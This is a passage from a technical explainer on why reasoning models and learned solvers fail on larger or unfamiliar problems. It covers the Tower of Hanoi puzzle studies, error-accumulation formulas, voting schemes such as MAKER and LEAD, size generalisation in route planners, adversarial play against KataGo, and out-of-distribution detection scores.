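In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), started a public argument about what such failures mean. It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of adjustable size. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

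The researchers mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their counterparts without long chains of thought. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer at first as the puzzles got larger, but got shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, usually with plenty of the token budget left.

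Adding a solution algorithm to the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps as well as finding a solution. This is a reasonable reading of the Tower of Hanoi results, although the algorithm was recursive, so the model had to keep track of many nested subproblems. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker because a model following that puzzle's pseudocode still has to search, trying possible moves and backing out of dead ends.

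*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment dated 10 June, attributed the collapse mainly to the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also pointed to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens fits the Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks but not for 13. In someone else's replication, a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long.

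Lawsen then asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials to draw a strong statistical conclusion. The test also does not show whether the models could have carried out the moves themselves. The program is a standard textbook exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that it probably appears in the training data.

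The objection about River Crossing was right, and the later version of the Apple study includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with at most 12 disks. But the token limit cannot explain most of the failures. A nine-disk solution needs only about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen notes that most models had collapsed before that size. Lawsen suggests that models may misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. That would explain missing moves, but not the wrong moves that the simulator also found. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves.

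A steady error rate would produce such early errors. If a model gets 1 per cent of moves wrong, its first error comes after about 100 moves on average, however long the solution is. But the same rate does not fit puzzles of every size. With eight disks, the first error typically came after 40 to 50 moves, which suggests an error rate of around 2 per cent. At that rate a model would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle only slightly more than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at it. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50, although it had got through more than 100 moves with ten. The error rate evidently depended on more than the number of moves already made.

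Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether the failures were due to chance. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, but at a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles when it picked at random and none at a temperature of zero, so unlucky picks cannot be the main cause. The failures could still come from small errors building up inside the network, because such errors can make a wrong token the most probable one.

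### Shorter answers and solvable puzzles

To test whether long answers were the problem, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 for a fixed number of moves at a time (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). Each request started from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks onwards. Having two copies of the model take turns made the results worse. The pair had difficulty with as few as four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution. The success rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials, but the output limit was clearly not the only obstacle.

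The results on River Crossing were very different once the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, and it did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three.

The larger puzzle has a longer solution but is much easier. With a boat for four, two complete pairs can cross, then one pair can return to pick up the next. Complete pairs are always safe together, so this pattern works for any number of pairs and takes 197 crossings for 100. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such pattern works, so the model has to search for one of very few valid sequences. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to the phase transition in random satisfiability problems.

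The same model could thus write out about 200 crossings but not the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, even in instalments. The two solutions are similar in length, so the more likely reason for the failure is how much the model has to keep track of. In River Crossing, each round trip is the same except for the name of the next pair, while in the Tower of Hanoi the next move depends on an arrangement of disks that keeps changing.

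Newer models still have this problem. In tests by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro lost accuracy on larger versions of puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi.

### A formula for errors that build up

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that models fail at long tasks because small errors build up, rather than because their reasoning collapses. In repetitive tasks such as addition, each step depends on only a few tokens, but attention also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. This introduces an error into the network's output vector, and the error tends to grow with the length of the task. The model still writes the right token until the error passes a threshold, after which it writes a wrong one.

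Let *c* be the length of the task, such as the number of digits to add. Raju and Netrapalli consider the largest error vector that arises while the model writes its answer. They assume that it has *q* independent components, each with a normal distribution around zero and a variance proportional to *c*². The answer is correct if the vector's length stays below the threshold, which happens with probability

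*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is its incomplete version, in which the integral that defines Γ stops at the second argument. The parameter *q* is the number of directions in which an error could plausibly lead to a wrong token, and *r* measures the noise relative to the threshold. Both must be estimated from data for each combination of model and prompt.

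For *q* = 2 the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares its values at *r* = 0.0001 with those for independent errors, using an error rate that makes the two agree at a length of 100.

| Length *c* | Correct with independent errors (%) | Correct according to the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89 | over 99.99 |
| 50 | 80 | 98 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |
| 400 | 16 | 6 |
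| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

According to the formula, a model is almost perfect on short tasks, but its accuracy falls quickly as tasks get longer. For very long tasks, accuracy declines in proportion to *c*^(−*q*), which is slower than the exponential decline that independent errors produce.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication and three versions of addition. They report that independent errors fit the data poorly, whereas their formula fits well in almost every case. (In the experiments of Laber, Shafi and colleagues, accuracy fell roughly exponentially, but those involved smaller models and somewhat different tasks.)

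Their version of the Tower of Hanoi separates the length of the answer from the number of disks. The puzzle always had ten disks, with randomly assigned labels, and the model had to write only the first *c* moves, following a rule in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased. In the fitted curves, it fell to about 60 per cent at 34 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 62 moves for Flash and 115 moves for Pro.

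The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their assumption that one fixed procedure produces all the answers. When the prompt specified a digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted Pro's results too.

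A good fit is only moderate evidence for the explanation based on attention, because many processes could produce high accuracy followed by a steep drop, and the tests measured answers rather than attention. The data also do not determine how fast the errors grow. A variance proportional to *c* fits about as well as one proportional to *c*², and Raju and Netrapalli prefer *c*² because it gives smaller, more interpretable values of *q*. Even with *c*², *q* is 0.56 for Pro on addition with a prescribed method, which makes little sense as a number of directions.

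An experiment with a different prompt gives the explanation some further support. If irrelevant tokens cause the errors, labels that make the relevant ones easier to find should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash treat numbers as polynomials when multiplying, which labelled each digit with its place. The length at which Flash's fitted accuracy is about 60 per cent rose from roughly 7 digits to 16, and Flash with the new prompt did better than Pro with the ordinary one. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication and told the model to check two of the steps carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

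### Errors that lead to more errors

An error may also make later errors more likely, because a language model takes its own earlier output as input. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which argues that performance on long tasks gets worse because models condition on their own earlier mistakes.

In the puzzle experiments, a single wrong move in the final answer makes it fail, so later errors cannot lower the score further. The effect can still matter for mistakes in the chain of thought, which a model might otherwise correct. It also matters in tasks that tolerate a few errors but not a long run of them.

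Pushkin and Abbé found that a good start has a corresponding benefit. They had models write eight moves of Checker Jumping from positions throughout the solution. When GPT-5.2's first move was right, its later moves remained highly accurate. The effect was weaker in OpenAI's o4-mini. Selection may explain some of this, since a correct first move is more common at easy positions, where the next few moves may be easy as well.

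### A million moves without an error

If irrelevant or mistaken text in the context causes errors, giving the model only what it needs for the next step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) applied this approach to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Its system, MAKER, prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, for one move at a time and produced all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

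Each request contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next request.

MAKER then used voting to correct errors. It put each request to the model repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

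1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Suppose *p* is 0.999. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. With a required lead of two votes, a wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the whole solution is right about 35 per cent of the time. With a required lead of three, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect solution is 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows slightly faster than the length of the task.

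This works only if each request covers a small part of the task. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, fewer than one in 20,000 replies of 10,000 moves would be entirely correct. Voting on such long replies would take far more computation, because the system would have to generate replies until several were correct.

The third part of the method was to discard suspicious replies, meaning those that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But discarding suspicious replies made it less common for the first two replies on a move to both be wrong, which had happened more often than it would have if errors were independent. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the right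 answer won.

In preliminary tests, the error rate per move hardly changed with the number of disks. This suggests that the error rate in the Apple study rose with puzzle size because the model had to work through a long solution in one context, rather than because positions with more disks are harder to handle. The comparison is imperfect because the models were different and MAKER's prompt stated the strategy as a simple rule for the next move.

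MAKER needed at least three replies for each move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest reply in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, and if every reply were that short, the output would still total about 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. An ordinary program can print the same moves in seconds, but they wanted to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks.

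The researchers also gave the model a great deal of knowledge in advance. The prompt contained the strategy, and they had already divided the task into single moves and decided what information to pass from one to the next. Because they knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and choose *k* before the full run. The result therefore shows that a model can execute a known procedure reliably, but not that it can find one.

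The lack of this help may also explain why Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had so little success with a similar idea. They reused the Apple prompts with minor changes, and those prompts did not give a strategy. They also did not use voting to correct errors before the next request.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini choose how to divide multiplication problems. It proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, then voted on the proposals and on the solutions. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 per cent of products of six-digit numbers. It is not clear how well this would work for problems that, unlike multiplication, have no well-known decomposition.

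### Moves that voting cannot correct

Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If a reply is right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong replies all agree, the right answer wins 23 per cent of votes that require a lead of three, and fewer than 2 per cent of those that require a lead of ten.

Pushkin and Abbé found moves of this kind in Checker Jumping. As in MAKER, the prompt included the optimal strategy and each request covered only one move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on every move. In Checker Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most moves, but with at least 12 checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time on a few moves. GPT-5.2 had such moves with 15 checkers of each colour. A single such move is enough to prevent a solution, because the next request starts from the wrong position and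 contains no history that might reveal the mistake.

Their remedy, LEAD, has the model look ahead when its answers for a move differ. For each move, the system first collects several independent answers, as many as there are checkers of each colour, and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, it has the model write the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. It rejects any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and the voting continues until one option is three votes ahead.

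Looking ahead can help because a wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct itself within the same reply. Starting one move earlier can also help, since a move that is hard at the start of a reply may be easier after a correct one. Eight-move sequences slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but raised it on the hardest ones, so it makes sense to use them only after a disagreement.

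The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle in Pushkin and Abbé's experiments. Each result is based on 50 runs. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini ran at a low reasoning setting.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One move at a time, with voting (%) | LEAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20 | 100 |
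| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 60 |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers per colour, none with 15 and nearly all with 16. If errors simply built up with length, the success rate would not rise again at 16. A few moves on which the model is consistently wrong could explain the pattern, if they occur at some sizes and not at others.

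LEAD helped most where ordinary voting failed completely, but Qwen did worse with it at 14 checkers per colour. It also uses more replies. For o4-mini with 13 checkers per colour, the first round alone takes 13 replies for each of 195 moves, or 2,535, while ordinary voting with a lead of three can finish with 585. More replies would not have fixed ordinary voting on the hardest moves, though, because extra votes only strengthen a wrong majority.

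Pushkin and Abbé also let models write as many moves as they chose before restarting from the new position. Asking for one move at a time was generally more reliable, but GPT-5.2 did better on large puzzles with the longer stretches. It could then make several easy moves before a difficult one instead of having to start with the difficult one.

Different models also had difficulty with largely different moves. Pushkin and Abbé measured the total variation distance between error distributions with 13 checkers per colour, and found that it was far larger between different models than between repeated samples from the same model. They suggest combining several models, so that one could supply the right answer where another is consistently wrong.

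## When a larger problem is also an unfamiliar one

A route planner trained on rounds of 50 stops has two difficulties with a round of 500. There are far more possible routes, and none of its training examples looked like the new round. If its route is much too long, either difficulty could be the cause. The two often occur together, partly because the computation needed to solve hard problems limits the examples a builder can train on.

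### Why training examples are small or easy

Supervised learning needs examples with correct answers, and for a hard problem somebody has to compute them. In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020), Joshi, Cappart and colleagues trained networks on 1.28 million solved cases of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The cases had only 20 to 50 cities, so an exact solver could label them quickly. Larger problems take much longer to solve. In *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026), a leading classical solver ran for 512 hours to produce reference solutions for one test set of delivery problems with 10,000 stops, and a training set would need many more solutions.

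A program can label problems without solving them by generating each one together with its answer. For instance, it can make a satisfiable formula by picking an assignment first and then writing only clauses that the assignment satisfies. But Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that no fast generator of labelled examples can cover all instances of an NP-complete problem, provided that NP differs from coNP.

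The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, meaning proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP is defined the same way for "yes" answers. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but no one knows a kind of short proof that exists for every unsatisfiable formula. If there were one, NP would equal coNP. Most theorists believe that the two differ, which would imply P ≠ NP.

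Suppose a generator runs in polynomial time, always gives the right label, and can produce every unsatisfiable formula. It makes its random choices by flipping coins, so for each unsatisfiable formula, some sequence of flips yields that formula with the label "unsatisfiable". That sequence is a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, because anyone can rerun the generator with the same flips and check the output. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. So unless NP equals coNP, a polynomial-time generator that always gives the right label must leave out some unsatisfiable formulas.

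The formulas that the generator does produce form an easier problem. The coin flips used to generate each formula prove whether it is satisfiable, so deciding this for generated formulas is in both NP and coNP, which means it cannot be NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) unless the two classes are equal. A network could therefore classify every generated formula correctly without having learned to solve satisfiability in general, and a test set from the same generator would not reveal this.

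How much easier the generated problem is depends on the generator. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an artificial NP-hard problem in which the first bit of long inputs from any fast generator almost always matches the label. In other cases, the generated problem could still be hard. Factoring large whole numbers can be put as a yes-or-no question in both NP and coNP, and cryptographers have long relied on its difficulty. The theorem also doesn't establish how many instances a generator misses, or whether a user would ever encounter them.

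Their experiment shows what can go wrong in practice. The task was to decide whether every result of one database query must also be a result of another, whatever the database contains. For example, the answer is yes if the first query finds customers in Leeds who bought a bicycle and the second finds all customers in Leeds. This problem is NP-complete. The researchers labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. Networks trained on 15 million pairs scored 94.2 per cent on new pairs generated by the same procedure.

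The networks did worse on the set of all 537 million pairs in which each query has two conditions, although always answering "no" would have scored above 90 per cent. These pairs were tiny, and training had included queries of that length, so a large search cannot explain the failure. The networks had evidently learned something about the rewriting procedure. This result concerns one generator with one flaw, and a better generator might have produced a more useful network, but the theorem rules out a fast generator with no gaps.

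The theorem applies only to generators that supply labels. A builder can still label small instances with a slow solver, or use reinforcement learning. Training a route planner with reinforcement learning requires only the length of each route the planner proposes.

### From small tours to large ones

The usual measure of a learned route planner is its optimality gap, the percentage by which its tours are longer than the shortest possible ones. With a gap of 10 per cent, a planner produces a 330-kilometre tour where the shortest is 300 kilometres. *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019) trained identical networks on problems with 20, 50 or 100 cities and tested each network on all three sizes. The networks built a tour one city at a time, always choosing the city they rated most likely to come next.

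| Training | Gap on 20 cities (%) | Gap on 50 cities (%) | Gap on 100 cities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 20 cities | 0.4 | 9.3 | 32.3 |
| Supervised, 50 cities | 9.1 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Supervised, 100 cities | 48.7 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement, 20 cities | 0.4 | 4.5 | 15.2 |
| Reinforcement, 50 cities | 1.4 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement, 100 cities | 13.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The most telling result is that the supervised network trained on 100 cities produced tours 48.7 per cent longer than optimal on 20-city problems. A 20-city problem is much easier than a 100-city one, and an ordinary program can solve it exactly in under a second. The unfamiliar size can therefore explain the network's error, but computational explosion cannot.

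Both causes may contribute to failure on larger problems, and the table allows a rough division between them. With reinforcement learning, the network trained on 20 cities had a gap of 15.2 per cent on 100-city problems, while the one trained on 100 cities had a gap of 4.9 per cent. About ten points therefore come from the mismatch in size. The other five could reflect the difficulty of the problem, too little training or the limits of the network.

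A wider search helped only some of the networks. With beam search, which kept the 1,280 most promising partial tours at each step, the gap of the supervised 100-city network on 20 cities fell from 48.7 to 8.0 per cent. The gap of the supervised 20-city network on 100 cities fell only from 32.3 to 27.9 per cent. When that network instead drew 1,280 random tours from its own probabilities and kept the shortest, the gap was 43.2 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for a single tour built from its top choices, because its probabilities were a poor guide on an unfamiliar size.

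The 2020 study tested networks on 10 to 200 cities, mostly after training on 20 to 50. Mixing those sizes in training helped within that range but not beyond it. At 200 cities, only a network trained on 100 beat furthest insertion, a simple rule that builds a tour by repeatedly inserting a distant city. A network trained on 200 cities for nearly 500 hours did not beat the rule.

Joshi and colleagues also found one way that larger problems can make a network perform worse. Their network combined information from each city's nearest neighbours, and the number of neighbours was a fifth of the number of cities, so each city had 10 neighbours in a 50-city problem and 40 in a 200-city one. If the network adds up the neighbours' values, the sums become about four times as large, and the later layers receive numbers unlike any from training. Networks that took the mean or the maximum did better on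 large problems. The choice made no difference within the training range, so an ordinary test could not have shown which was better.

### Newer solvers

Solvers from 2025 and 2026 handle much larger problems, but many still do badly at sizes they weren't trained on. Davidovitch and colleagues compared several with their own system, ResizeCO. Most of the strongest are diffusion solvers, which are trained to restore good tours from partly erased or scrambled versions. The table gives optimality gaps in per cent, with the training size before the arrow and the test size after it.

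| Solver | 100 → 500 cities | 500 → 1,000 cities | 1,000 → 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSCO (2025) | 3.88 | 0.25 | 24.97 |
| GenSCO, ten times as long | 3.06 | 0.14 | 24.38 |
| MaskCO (2026) | 3.99 | 0.66 | 5.26 |
| MaskCO, ten times as long | 3.18 | 0.14 | 4.75 |
| ResizeCO (2026) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 2.05 |
| LKH-3 (classical), fastest setting | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

GenSCO and MaskCO performed well when the number of cities doubled, and running them longer removed much of the remaining gap. When the number of cities grew fivefold or tenfold, ten times as much computation helped far less.

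ResizeCO's advantage comes largely from training at the target size. After supervised training on small problems, it is trained by reinforcement learning on large ones, with route length as the only feedback. It needed both stages to reach a gap of 0.33 per cent at 500 cities. The gap was 2.71 per cent without the reinforcement learning and 2.29 per cent without the supervised training. The experiment did not include a version given the same amount of extra training on small problems, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

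The classical solver, LKH-3, still found shorter tours, but at 10,000 cities it took 5.6 minutes for the test set, compared with 34 seconds for ResizeCO. ResizeCO did better on deliveries by vehicles of limited capacity, where its routes for 10,000 stops were 0.1 per cent shorter than reference solutions that had taken 512 hours. But these problems had randomly scattered stops, like those in training. On real-world layouts with 7,000 to 15,000 stops, its routes were 8.6 per cent longer than the reference solutions. The two tests used different references, but the unfamiliar geometry probably explains much of the gap.

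A network can perform well at a size it was not trained on. In *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, Irazusta Garmendia (2026) trained a network to improve an existing tour by small changes. The network received the exact reduction in tour length from each possible change, a quantity that means the same in a tour of any size. After training on at most 100 cities, it had a gap of 1.1 per cent at 1,000 cities, compared with 36 per cent for the best earlier network of this type.

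Training on more examples of the same size can also improve results on larger problems. According to *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), raising the number of 100-city training examples from one million to ten million significantly improved results on problems with 200 to 1,000 cities.

In *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026), a model trained on 100 cities produced 1,000-city tours with an average length of 25.28, only 1 per cent longer than the 25.03 of a model trained on 1,000. The first model transferred well to the larger size, but its tours were not necessarily good. The best 1,000-city tours in tests by Davidovitch and colleagues averaged 23.12. If the two test sets are comparable, both models' tours were 8 or 9 per cent longer than the optimum, and the unfamiliar size explains only a small part of the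 first model's excess.

Recent models can still do worse on problem sizes they were not trained on. In *Geometric Self-Supervised Pre-training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a model trained only on 100-city problems produced 20-city tours 17 per cent longer than those of a model trained on problems with 20 to 50 cities.

### Search that relies on a learned evaluation

Many systems combine learning and search. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a program cannot search to the end of the game. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning from each position. Before each move, a tree search looks ahead from the most promising suggestions, and the network evaluates a set number of positions, called visits. KataGo learned by playing against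 itself, so positions that strong play rarely produces may be almost absent from its training.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position where a large group of KataGo's stones was in danger. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

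| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced its losses, but with only 50 games, the loss rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Searching that many visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

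Both causes of failure contribute to this. A deep enough search would find the capture, whatever the network's estimate, but the number of lines of play grows exponentially with depth. If a search considered three moves in every position, going from 4,096 visits to ten million would extend it from seven or eight moves ahead to fourteen or fifteen. KataGo's search is more selective and follows promising lines much further. However, it uses the network's estimates to choose those lines, so when the network wrongly rates the group as safe, the search may give few visits to the moves that threaten it.

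The first defence suggests that unfamiliarity was the underlying cause. After KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions of this kind, the original opponent's win rate fell to 0 out of 50 against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won again with a slight variation on its strategy. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for later defences.

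| Defence | Visits per move | New opponent's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on selected positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47 |
| The same, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65 |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and retraining | 65,536 | 42 |
| A transformer instead of KataGo's usual network | 65,536 | 78 |

After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier opponents almost every time, but not the newest one. People see the variations as similar and can easily learn to defend against them, but the program seems to have learned each one separately. Retraining did make attacks require more computation. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the program, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

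Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the attack also worked on a different kind of network. Their results date from 2024, and current programs may be harder to beat. The win rates also do not measure how often KataGo goes wrong in ordinary games, since the opponents were trained specifically to find its mistakes. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited this weakness.

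### How to tell the causes apart

Experiments that vary only the size of a problem change both its difficulty and its familiarity as it grows. Several other designs change one while holding the other as fixed as possible.

| Change | If unfamiliarity is the cause | If computation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances, same size and wording | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |
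| New wording, same underlying instance | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Larger instances that stay easy | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls little, if at all |
| Same instances, but a solver trained on that size | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays about the same |

Random 3SAT suits the first design because an experimenter can vary the difficulty by changing the ratio of clauses to variables while keeping the number of variables fixed. However, this also changes the length of the formula. A stricter version would fix the numbers of both variables and clauses, then sort the formulas by how many steps a standard solver needs. The hardest formulas may still be rare in the training data, so the experimenter should check whether adding more of them removes the drop.

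The second design can use rewritten statements like those in the paired benchmark of Sayeedi and colleagues, which kept the answer but removed the textbook wording. The rewrites must not make the statements much longer or hide information, because the problems would then take more work to solve as well as being less familiar.

Examples of the third design are River Crossing with 100 pairs, which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved, and the round trip through stops that all lie on a circle. A drop in accuracy would be evidence against explosive search as the cause, but it would not prove that unfamiliarity is the cause, because small errors also have more chances to build up in a long answer. Asking for a one-word answer, such as which stop comes after a given one, reduces that problem.

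The fourth design is the comparison in the 2019 travelling salesman study. It requires control over training, so outsiders can rarely use it on commercial language models. It also helps to test a solver on smaller problems than it trained on, because they need less computation even though they are less like the training data.

Giving a system more time is a poor test of which cause explains a failure. KataGo lost less often with more search, even though its underlying fault was a wrong evaluation. Conversely, extra time barely helps an exhaustive search, so a lack of improvement does not rule out a computational explosion.

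An experimenter can test whether the causes make each other worse by comparing all four combinations of easy or hard problems and familiar or unfamiliar wording. Sayeedi and colleagues reported averages that allow a rough check. Accuracy on the NP-complete problems was 71 per cent of accuracy on their polynomial-time counterparts with the original wording, and 74 per cent with the new wording. The two effects therefore roughly multiplied, as they would if they were independent. However, most failures in that benchmark came from faulty programs, not from searches that ran out of time.

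## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to predict

The delivery firm's classifier has no label for an auto-rickshaw, but it could still avoid a mistake by making no prediction. To do this, it needs a way to detect that the picture is unlike its training examples, and a rule for deciding when an error is likely enough to withhold a prediction.

### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector accepts inputs at or above the threshold and flags the rest. Most detectors compute the score from an already trained classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide these scores into those based on the classifier's logits and those based on its features, the numbers that the second-to-last layer passes to the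 last one.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is just the classifier's confidence in its top label:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*(*k*|*x*)

The energy score uses the logits *f*ₖ(*x*) directly:

*s*(*x*) = ln Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*))

The energy is the negative of this number, so familiar inputs have low energy. The two scores can disagree because the softmax function ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of 8, 2, 1 and 1 give a maximum probability of 0.996 and an energy score of 8.0. Lowering all four logits by 5 leaves the probability at 0.996 but reduces the energy score to 3.0. The level may help identify unfamiliar inputs, since Kang and colleagues found that such inputs often produce weaker signals inside a network.

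The Mahalanobis score works on the features *z*. The builder calculates the average features μ_c of each class *c* in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual variation:

*s*(*x*) = −min_c (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the nearest average along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. An input 2 units away along the second feature has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, because the training examples hardly vary in that direction.

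Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's quality. The first is the AUROC, which is the AUC that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia. For a detector, it is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one (0.5 is chance). The second is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection, or FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs.

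### Why likelihood fails as a score

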